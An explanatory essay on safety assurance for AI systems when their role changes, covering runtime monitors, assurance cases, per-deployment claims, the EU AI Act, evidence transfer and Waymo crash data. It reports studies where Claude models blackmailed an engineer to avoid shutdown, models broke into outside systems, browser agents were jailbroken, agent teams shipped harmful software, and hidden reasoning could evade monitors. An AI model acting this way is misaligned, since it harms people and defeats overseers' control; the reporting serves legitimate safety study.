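In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) made a simulated car's driving AI fail to detect a stationary obstacle and compared three designs over ten runs each.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AI with an earlier monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
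| AI with a monitor that also uses lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The earlier monitor prevented every crash but also stopped the car for an obstacle that was not in its way. The new monitor brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's lane. It gets the lane positions from the AI, which designers of such monitors normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is acceptable for obstacle-detection failures if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. If both fail at once, the new design can be riskier than the old one.

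These results come from clear daylight conditions, with working sensors, correct lane positions and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues say that crossing traffic remains an open problem. The false stops may be the more useful finding for drones. A monitor like the earlier one might rarely stop a drone unnecessarily over open farmland but do so constantly on a street, where harmless objects are always nearby.

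Even tiny error rates add up. Suppose an input monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 100,000. A 20-minute flight has 12,000 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>12,000</sup> ≈ 11%.

Over eight hours of flying, the chance of at least one false alarm is 94 per cent, and the expected number is almost three. If the drone meets unfamiliar conditions on one flight in 1,000, roughly one alarm in a hundred is genuine. A false-exclusion budget of one per cent would produce about 120 false alarms per flight. Setting the budget at one in 100,000 instead requires at least about 100,000 held-back records.

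Requiring five alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but leave the drone too little room to stop. At ten checks a second, the requirement delays detection by 0.4 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels another 4 metres in that time, which brings its total stopping distance to 20.5 metres when it has only 20. The requirement would also prevent fewer false alarms than if errors on successive checks were independent, because low sun that confuses the camera once will probably confuse it on the next four checks.

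People respond to false alarms by switching monitors off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable Auto GCAS. The designers asked pilots to fly at the ground and start to recover when they felt they had to, then used the results to set the system to act only after an alert pilot would have. They could run this study because the danger was well defined, but nobody can run a similar one for a monitor that flags unusual images.

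### Safety arguments that change with the data

Monitors can also show that a safety argument no longer holds. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking claims in an assurance case to monitors on the working system. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation.

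If a monitor detects that an assumption is false, the software reopens the matching claim and attaches the log. Other claims have a confidence score and reopen if it falls below a set level, such as 0.95. Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first. So far the team has built only the design stage, in which a tool rewrites parts of the argument when the results of mathematical checks change. It is still unknown whether reopening claims during operation prevents accidents.

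Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, recalculate confidence while a self-parking car is moving, using measurements such as light, fog and rain. They also use simulated drives to refine the ODD's limits. Someone needs to check the refined limits, because under one set of rules heavy rain at high speed apparently falls inside the ODD only when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, the reverse of what an engineer would expect.

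For the inspection drone, reopening claims during flight could improve on a paper safety case. If a people-counting monitor checked the claim "the ground below is clear," that claim would reopen on the first flight over the street. Claims without a monitor would stay closed. The software also has to trigger a fallback when a claim reopens, because correcting the safety case after the flight doesn't protect the people under the drone.

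### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

Runtime assurance is most persuasive when one fallback is safe everywhere, but few fallbacks are. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the drone's monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence, to keep it from reaching a populated area. If the operator moved the route over a town, the same fallback could bring the drone down on the residents it is meant to protect.

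The nuclear robot halts when radiation passes an upper threshold, and it stops responding to its operator until someone retrieves it. This may be sensible for a patrol in an empty building. If the robot's new job were to lead workers out during a leak, stopping in a narrow corridor could trap them. Handing control to a person as a fallback has the same weakness, since it works only if that person is ready.

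The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with this problem by ranking "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and by barring the automatic pull-up during landing and aerial refuelling. The aircraft's physics are the same at those times, but pulling up sharply beside a tanker could cause a collision. Even this simple system therefore needs information about what the aircraft is doing.

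Some changes of purpose do not show up in the data. The owner might first use the drone's crack reports to decide where a mason should look, and later to decide whether to reopen a pavement without sending a mason. The route, speed, light and photographs can all stay the same, so every physical limit holds and no image looks unfamiliar. But a missed crack, which used to delay a repair, could now kill someone. More accurate sensors would not help, because the change is in how people use the reports.

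### Setting limits for each mission

Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that engineers should choose limits and fallbacks for each mission. Auto GCAS already has a normal setting and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and conditional certificates use a similar principle. ASTM's approach also supports this reply. Nagarajan and colleagues say that every operating point needs a monitor to detect misbehaviour and a fallback to keep the system safe. If either is missing, engineers must develop it or forbid operation at that point.

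This is a good reply, and the street example shows why different settings are necessary. A monitor that always braked 16.5 metres from an obstacle would never let the drone get close enough to inspect a wall. The new settings still need their own evidence.

| Part | Farm | Street | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 11 metres per second, with 20 metres to stop | 3.5 metres per second, with 3 metres to stop | Braking tests in gusts between buildings |
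| Input check | Compares images with those of pipes | Compares images with those of building fronts | Held-back images of buildings in varied light |
| Fallback | Land on the spot | Fly to an empty flat roof | Flights with satellite and radio signals blocked |
| Choice of settings | Farm file | Street file | Tests that the drone rejects the wrong file |

The order of priorities may change too. NASA, whose drone research led to the ASTM standard, included rules for when protecting human life should come before protecting the vehicle. The best choice over an empty field is often the one that saves the drone, but over a street it might be better to fly into a blank wall than to land in a crowd. Someone has to decide that beforehand and test it.

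The earlier formula for injuries per hour gives an idea of how much testing the monitor and fallback would need. If nothing recovered the drone, unsupervised street flight would be a thousand times as dangerous as the farm work that the authority accepted. To match the farm, the monitor and fallback must recover the drone from 999 of every 1,000 faults. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, the owner would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

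Engineers could run many of these trials in simulation and replace some with mathematical proof, particularly for braking. Farm trials would provide little evidence about the street fallback, because it is a different manoeuvre. Some faults also need different hardware. If a motor fails, switching to simpler software won't keep the drone in the air, but a parachute might slow its fall.

Once this work is done, the owner could retrain the navigation AI many times without repeating most of it, provided the monitor and fallback could handle the ways the new versions failed. The crack detector would not benefit in the same way. A monitor can stop the drone before it hits a wall, but no safe manoeuvre can correct a false report that the stone is sound.

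## Whether limits can be set for general-purpose AI models

The inspection drone has three modes and two missions, so an engineer can list all its roles. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model such as Claude or GPT, which can draft a poem, answer a medical question or operate a company's software. Its developer releases it before customers have thought of most of its uses. Some safety engineers conclude that it is possible to certify particular uses of such a model, but not the model as a whole. Developers test the models broadly and add safeguards for each use.

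### Safety only within a stated domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) starts from the engineering meaning of safety, which is preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment. AI developers often call a model safe if it follows human values and intentions. Khlaaf, who worked on system safety at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, classes that as a requirement. Meeting it doesn't make a system safe, because a system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still hurt someone.

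Whether an output is hazardous also depends on where it is used. A made-up drug dose does no harm in a novel but could kill a patient. Assessors must know the operating conditions before they can list the hazards, so they can never complete the list for a model with unlimited uses. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

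Khlaaf proposes writing an operational design domain (ODD) for each use, with headings for the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm can start, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations, score each hazard by its probability and severity, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. A bank and a hospital that buy the same model need separate assessments. Khlaaf also distinguishes nine kinds of "human in the loop", since the phrase alone doesn't specify what the person does.

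Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the argument to military use. They argue that good scores on puzzles and other general tasks are no evidence that a model can identify a target or support a commander, and that training a model for everything adds ways for it to fail. They also want elected bodies and regulators, rather than the companies that sell the models, to decide how much risk is tolerable, as happened with nuclear power. On one established scale, the safety integrity level, the chance that a safety function fails when needed is 1 to 10 per cent at the lowest level and at most 0.01 per cent at the strictest. Showing that a model meets the strictest level by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, all under mission conditions, by the same calculation as for the drone's fallback.

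The weak point is estimating how often a machine-learning system will fail. Khlaaf acknowledges that this is an open problem, because designers choose the learning method but don't decide what the system learns. Narrowing the domain makes the hazards easier to list, but it doesn't provide the failure rates.

### Broad tests and added safeguards

Developers start with the model. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes testing whether models stay honest and harmless "under a broad range of circumstances", and managing risks through both the models and "the safety structures we build around them".

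This makes sense for dangers that are present however the model is used. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon can do so whether it is used as a homework tutor or in a laboratory. If experts try hard to get the explanation and fail, that result is evidence about every use, including uses nobody has thought of. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses several such arguments from inability, including a published template for showing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills.

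The argument no longer holds once a model has the ability, and developers then have to rely on safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that are meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past them at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated attacker with the results of its reward programmes between April and September.

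Khlaaf and Myers West object when developers call such work a safety case. In Google DeepMind's framework, for example, a safety case helps to set a target for robustness, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets an existing target. The wording matters because a military buyer may take the term to mean that the model meets established standards. But the two camps are also largely concerned with different hazards. Broad tests can show that a model is too dangerous to release for any purpose, but not that it reads X-rays well enough for a particular hospital, and the hospital's own assessment is unlikely to cover weapons.

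### What a claim about one deployment has to specify

Several recent proposals tie safety claims to a particular deployment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, limits every claim to a stated configuration, set of tasks, environment, division of authority and body of evidence. An imaginary energy company that uses a general-purpose model to handle billing questions might make the following claim.

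| Part of the claim | The company's deployment | A change that goes outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated version with fixed instructions | The developer replaces that version |
| Tools | Reads accounts and drafts refunds | Sends emails as well |
| Permissions | One customer's account at a time, refunds up to £50 | Access to the whole customer database |
| Task types | Billing questions | Reports of a smell of gas |
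| Supervision | An employee approves every refund | An employee checks one refund in twenty |

The model version is the hardest part to keep fixed. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies rely on a supplier's model, which the supplier may update without notice. A company may then no longer be running the system it assessed. An update can also weaken supervision. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads the written reasoning could therefore miss more after an update, even if the monitor had not changed.

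Tools and permissions need separate entries because the damage a tool can do depends on what it can reach. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration connected a test environment to the internet. Institutions also set some limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from entering at certain hours. If the robot enters during those hours, the guarantees lapse even if it moves well.

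The type of task also determines the standard of comparison. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems do work that has no agreed right answers, so assessors compare them with the people or software already doing it, even though nobody formally certified those either. Being no worse than a company's billing clerks might be a reasonable standard for an AI system handling refunds, but it is useless for one handling gas leaks.

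The number of combinations grows even faster here than it did for the drone. A company with ten optional tools can combine them in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways, not counting differences in tasks or permissions. If it assesses only the combinations it uses and blocks the rest, it loses some of the flexibility it was paying for.

For vehicles, drones and robots, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the claim depend less on the model. The model would help interpret scenes and suggest plans, and other software would check its output against explicit rules, with a Simplex-style fallback. This is harder for the energy company because it would need explicit rules for what counts as a good answer to a customer.

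### From chat to tools

Narrow claims matter partly because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to others. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving a web browser to models that refuse harmful requests in chat (*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*). After people reworded 100 harmful requests, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of them, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. Those models are now old, and the rewording probably explains part of the result.

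Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools. This had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. But in tests set in fictional scenarios where the model could act on its own, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

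The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They measured how often it took the harmful option in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
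| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice chats worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like the tests, although the model in the chats never used a tool or faced a dilemma of its own. The chats also improved the trained model's results on a broader automated audit more than the test-like dilemmas did. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

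Other training carried over too. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also helped somewhat, though the model never needed the tools.

But Anthropic also has examples of training that did not carry over to new situations. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. In situations very unlike its training, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

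These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues selected the methods that worked best and tried them mostly on older, smaller models. The energy company still can't tell from the type of training whether a model will behave well with the refund tool. It would have to test the model with the tool, preferably on cases unlike the ones the developer trained on.

### From one agent to a team

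A company can also change a model's role by splitting a job among several copies of it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting projects and two programming tasks. The consulting projects were based on US enforcement cases, including one against a bank over discriminatory lending.

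With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores, but excluding them still left a gap of 2.27 points. Teams refused less often partly because agents stopped emailing colleagues that would not take part. An AI model did the scoring, but human raters who read 74 of the proposals also found a gap. Teams did better on business goals, so a company that looked only at those would have a reason to switch from single agents to teams.

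Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause, using five Claude models. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating *n* of the 100 test patients cost an average of

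500 + 35*n* dollars.

The budget therefore covered only 14 treatments. Since 28 of the patients had sepsis, software that kept to the budget would miss at least half of them.

The other programming task was to recommend 50 articles from a set of 90, about half of which were misinformation. The false articles tended to attract more readers, so here too safety conflicted with a business goal. The researchers typically ran each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

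| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Recommended articles free of misinformation, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
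| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

With Mythos Preview, the teams' software missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' software. Yet the same model had the smallest gap between teams and single agents on the news task. A developer who tested it only on news would have concluded that its teams were almost as safe as single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes charge of the whole. They recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though they explained the news results less well.

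Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety specification and give one programmer authority to fix any part of the program. On the news task, this brought teams to within a few points of single agents of the same model, except for Claude Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind.

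Both studies deliberately made safety conflict with business goals, so they don't show how often teams do worse in ordinary work. Shen and colleagues also say that not every model has the gap. But each comparison used the same model and task, so the energy company should add a row to its claim for the number of agents and which of them is responsible for the whole job.

### A changed purpose under the EU's AI Act

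The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks, whatever customers use the models for. Its stricter rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is intended for, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

Article 25 covers people who change that purpose. Suppose a shop licenses a general-purpose chatbot to write adverts and then uses it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk purpose, so the shop legally becomes the system's "provider" and takes on duties that normally fall on the maker, such as risk management and technical documentation. The original provider has to cooperate and supply information unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with a line in its terms. The shop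 then has to document a system it didn't build, with no right to the developer's help.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Removing a human supervisor could qualify, because the Act requires human oversight. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count, much as with the FDA's change control plans. In recruitment and most other high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

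The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act covers new tools less well. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. Connecting a chatbot to a bank account requires no retraining, so it does not meet that threshold. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on those uses come from other laws, the armed forces' own rules and any contract terms the supplier can negotiate.

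### Who decides what Claude may do for the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over such contract terms in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept any restriction on lawful uses. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued in March.

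Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select targets with no human involved. It said the law on surveillance does not yet account for AI that can assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life. It also told the courts that the government was punishing it for expressing these views.

The department replied that the military decides how to conduct lawful operations and that a supplier should have no veto. It already had rules on autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09. It also argued that a company able to alter its model could interfere with the model during an operation.

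So far the courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

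The majority's reasoning is awkward for anyone who has to keep a safety case up to date, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw needs to be able to change or restrict the model, and the court counted much the same ability as a risk. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a design that keeps models replaceable and leaves control with the state. A government could then drop a supplier it distrusts, but the replacement would be a different model and need its own evidence.

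The courts are deciding whether the government may penalise a supplier for insisting on limits. Their decision will not settle whether Claude would be safe in the disputed missions. Khlaaf argues that company "red lines" and narrow ideas of human oversight distract from how often generative AI gets things wrong. Anthropic's point about weapons does concern reliability, but neither side appears to have published the mission-specific evidence that Khlaaf's approach would require.

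A supplier can also change its own limits without any new test results. The AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* recounts that OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until the company removed the ban in 2024.

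## How far evidence from one role counts in another

Every approach described so far reuses some old evidence in a new role, but the approaches differ in how much. The FAA let engine records from ordinary routes count towards longer flights over oceans, whereas the FDA wanted a new trial when an eye test moved to a handheld camera. A simple formula explains part of the difference. It works only when the new role changes how often a system meets each kind of condition but not how the system behaves in those conditions.

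### Moving a van to the town centre

An imaginary delivery van drives itself around an industrial estate while an employee in the cab supervises. Its operational profile is the share of its hours that it spends in each kind of condition. If those shares are *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the collision rates in the same conditions are *λ*<sub>1</sub>, *λ*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the van's overall rate is

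*Λ* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> + …

The owner now wants to use the van in a town centre.

| Condition | Collisions per million hours | Share of hours on the estate | Share of hours in the town centre | New share divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet roads | 1 | 90% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Busy roads | 10 | 9% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Streets full of pedestrians | 100 | 1% | 30% | 30 |

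On the estate, the van has 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.8 collisions per million hours. In the town centre, it has 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 35.2, about 13 times as many. The software is unchanged, and the van drives as well as before on each kind of road.

The calculation assumes that the conditions don't overlap and that together they cover all of the van's use. It also assumes that the rate in each condition is the same in both places, so a crowded street in town must be no more dangerous than one on the estate. Switching between conditions must add no danger of its own. The van, its software and the supervisor's part must stay the same, and "collision" must be defined the same way in both roles.

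### What a clean record supports

In practice nobody knows the three rates. The owner has only a test record, say 100,000 hours on the estate without a collision. If the overall rate is *Λ* per hour, the chance of driving *T* hours without a collision is *e*<sup>−*ΛT*</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *ΛT* is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*, or 3 in 100,000 per hour. At the rates in the table, the van had a 76 per cent chance of driving those hours without a collision.

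The record is much weaker evidence for use in town, because only 1,000 of the 100,000 hours were on crowded streets. A clean 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000 per hour there. If the van spends 30 per cent of its time on such streets, the overall bound is 0.3 × 3/1,000, or 90 in 100,000 per hour, which is 30 times the bound for the estate.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, prove the general rule. The bound grows by the largest ratio of new share to old share, which is 30 in the table's last column. The reason is that a clean record limits only a weighted total,

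*t*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ 3,

where *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the hours tested in each condition. A cautious assessor has to suppose that all the danger the record allows sits in the condition where it would do most harm in the new role. If the van had never met a crowded street, its rate there could be anything, and the record would give no bound at all for the town centre.

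The true rate in the example, 35.2 per million hours, is far below the bound of 900 per million, but the owner can't know that without more testing. To get back to the original bound, the van would need 41,000 more hours on busy roads and 29,000 more on crowded streets, all without a collision. Starting afresh would take 100,000 hours, so the old record saves 30 per cent of the testing. The van would probably fail these extra tests, and correctly so, because its true rate in town is above the original bound of 30 per million.

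Bishop and Povyakalo developed the rule for nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something goes wrong. The safety standard IEC 61508 allows engineers to use failure-free tests to bound the chance of failure only if the tests match the mix of events in real operation. In one example, engineers run 3,000 tests, of which only six cover a rare type of event. If that event makes up 10 per cent of real demands instead of 0.2 per cent, the bound rises about fortyfold. Adding 300 tests of the rare event beforehand, 10 per cent more tests, would have limited the rise to a factor of about 2.2. A developer who expects to use a system in a new role later can likewise test rare conditions more than the current role requires.

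### Partial credit for old evidence

The rule above uses only the test record. Assessors often know more, for instance that engineers have verified part of the design. Bayesian methods can include such knowledge, but they normally require a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few people could defend a complete prior for a self-driving van. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that an assessor can defend, then uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

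Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure that a vehicle's chance of failure per trip is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where a false claim is hardest to expose. After *n* trips without a failure, confidence in the claim is

0.8 × 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> / (0.8 × 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.2 × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>).

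This gives 91 per cent after 1,000 trips and 96 per cent after 2,000. Without the assessor's initial belief, reaching 95 per cent would take about 3,000 trips. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to road tests that include a few failures.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an assessor wants to know how much a self-driving car's winter driving in a city counts as evidence for summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

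A longer winter record adds little beyond that. It can make the assessor surer that the car is safe in winter, but it can't remove the 10 per cent doubt about whether summer is worse. The example also assumes that the car itself hasn't changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work.

This is a sensible compromise between counting old evidence in full and discarding it, but it helps most with the easiest changes of role. Nobody could honestly be 90 per cent confident that a town centre is no more dangerous than an industrial estate. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows how safe operation on a small scale can justify gradually wider use, but it has the same difficulty. Its basic model assumes that every demand on the system has the same chance of a mishap. That may be reasonable for more trips around the estate, but not for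 the van's first trip into town.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals have been more open than most industries about testing how well evidence transfers. The Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning tool, scores each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021 Wong and colleagues checked the original version at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tool missed two thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients.

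Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original version. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected what doctors had noticed. Hospitals differ in how early their doctors act, and reweighting the Michigan results for another hospital's mix of patients would not correct for this, because the error rate for the same kind of patient can differ between hospitals.

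In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| Health system | AUC, each visit judged as a whole | AUC, each score judged by the next four hours | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
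|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the alert threshold did not carry over between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Local tuning probably explains some of the difference in thresholds, because each hospital was in effect running its own model.

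The two AUC columns cover the same model, patients and hospitals but use different definitions of a correct prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The first column gives the AUC for whole visits. The second gives the AUC for individual scores, each checked against whether sepsis began in the next four hours, and it is lower at all four sites. Checking each score against whether sepsis began at any later point in the stay lowers the AUC further, to 0.76 at Emory, for example. An AUC for one way of using the scores therefore doesn't carry over to another. All these figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

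The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's prediction tools and finds that they did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, and that their results varied widely. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the sepsis model locally. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 still used the first.

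### Waymo's new cities

The largest body of evidence about moving an AI system to new places comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, which only makes sense if the humans drive in similar places. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) therefore reweights the human rate to match where Waymo's cars go.

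Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20 per cent of their driving downtown, their citywide average is 3.6. A taxi fleet that does 80 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with 8.4, the rate human drivers would have with that mix. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is less than half that of human drivers on the same mix of streets, though slightly above the citywide average.

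Crash risk also varies with the time of day. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people do 1.5 per cent of their driving between midnight and 4 am, when their crash rate is two to six times the average. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's cars. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer crashes with injuries than people would have had at the same places and times, and 189 of these avoided crashes were between 8 pm and 4 am.

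Waymo also regularly publishes results by city, adjusted for location but not for time of day. By June 2026 it had driven 271 million miles with no human driver.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles, millions | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
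| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Reweighting the human rate shows how Waymo compares with people in a given city, but not whether its record in one city predicts its record in the next. The injury figures are encouraging on that second point. The human rate varies more than threefold between cities, but Waymo's highest rate is only about 1.7 times its lowest. The combined rate in the other four cities would have predicted about six injury crashes in Atlanta, and Waymo had about seven.

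Seven crashes is a small sample, so Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. Waymo also chose the cities and decided when its cars were ready for each, so the cities aren't a random sample. None of them gets much snow, so the record gives no direct evidence about how the cars would perform in a Boston winter.

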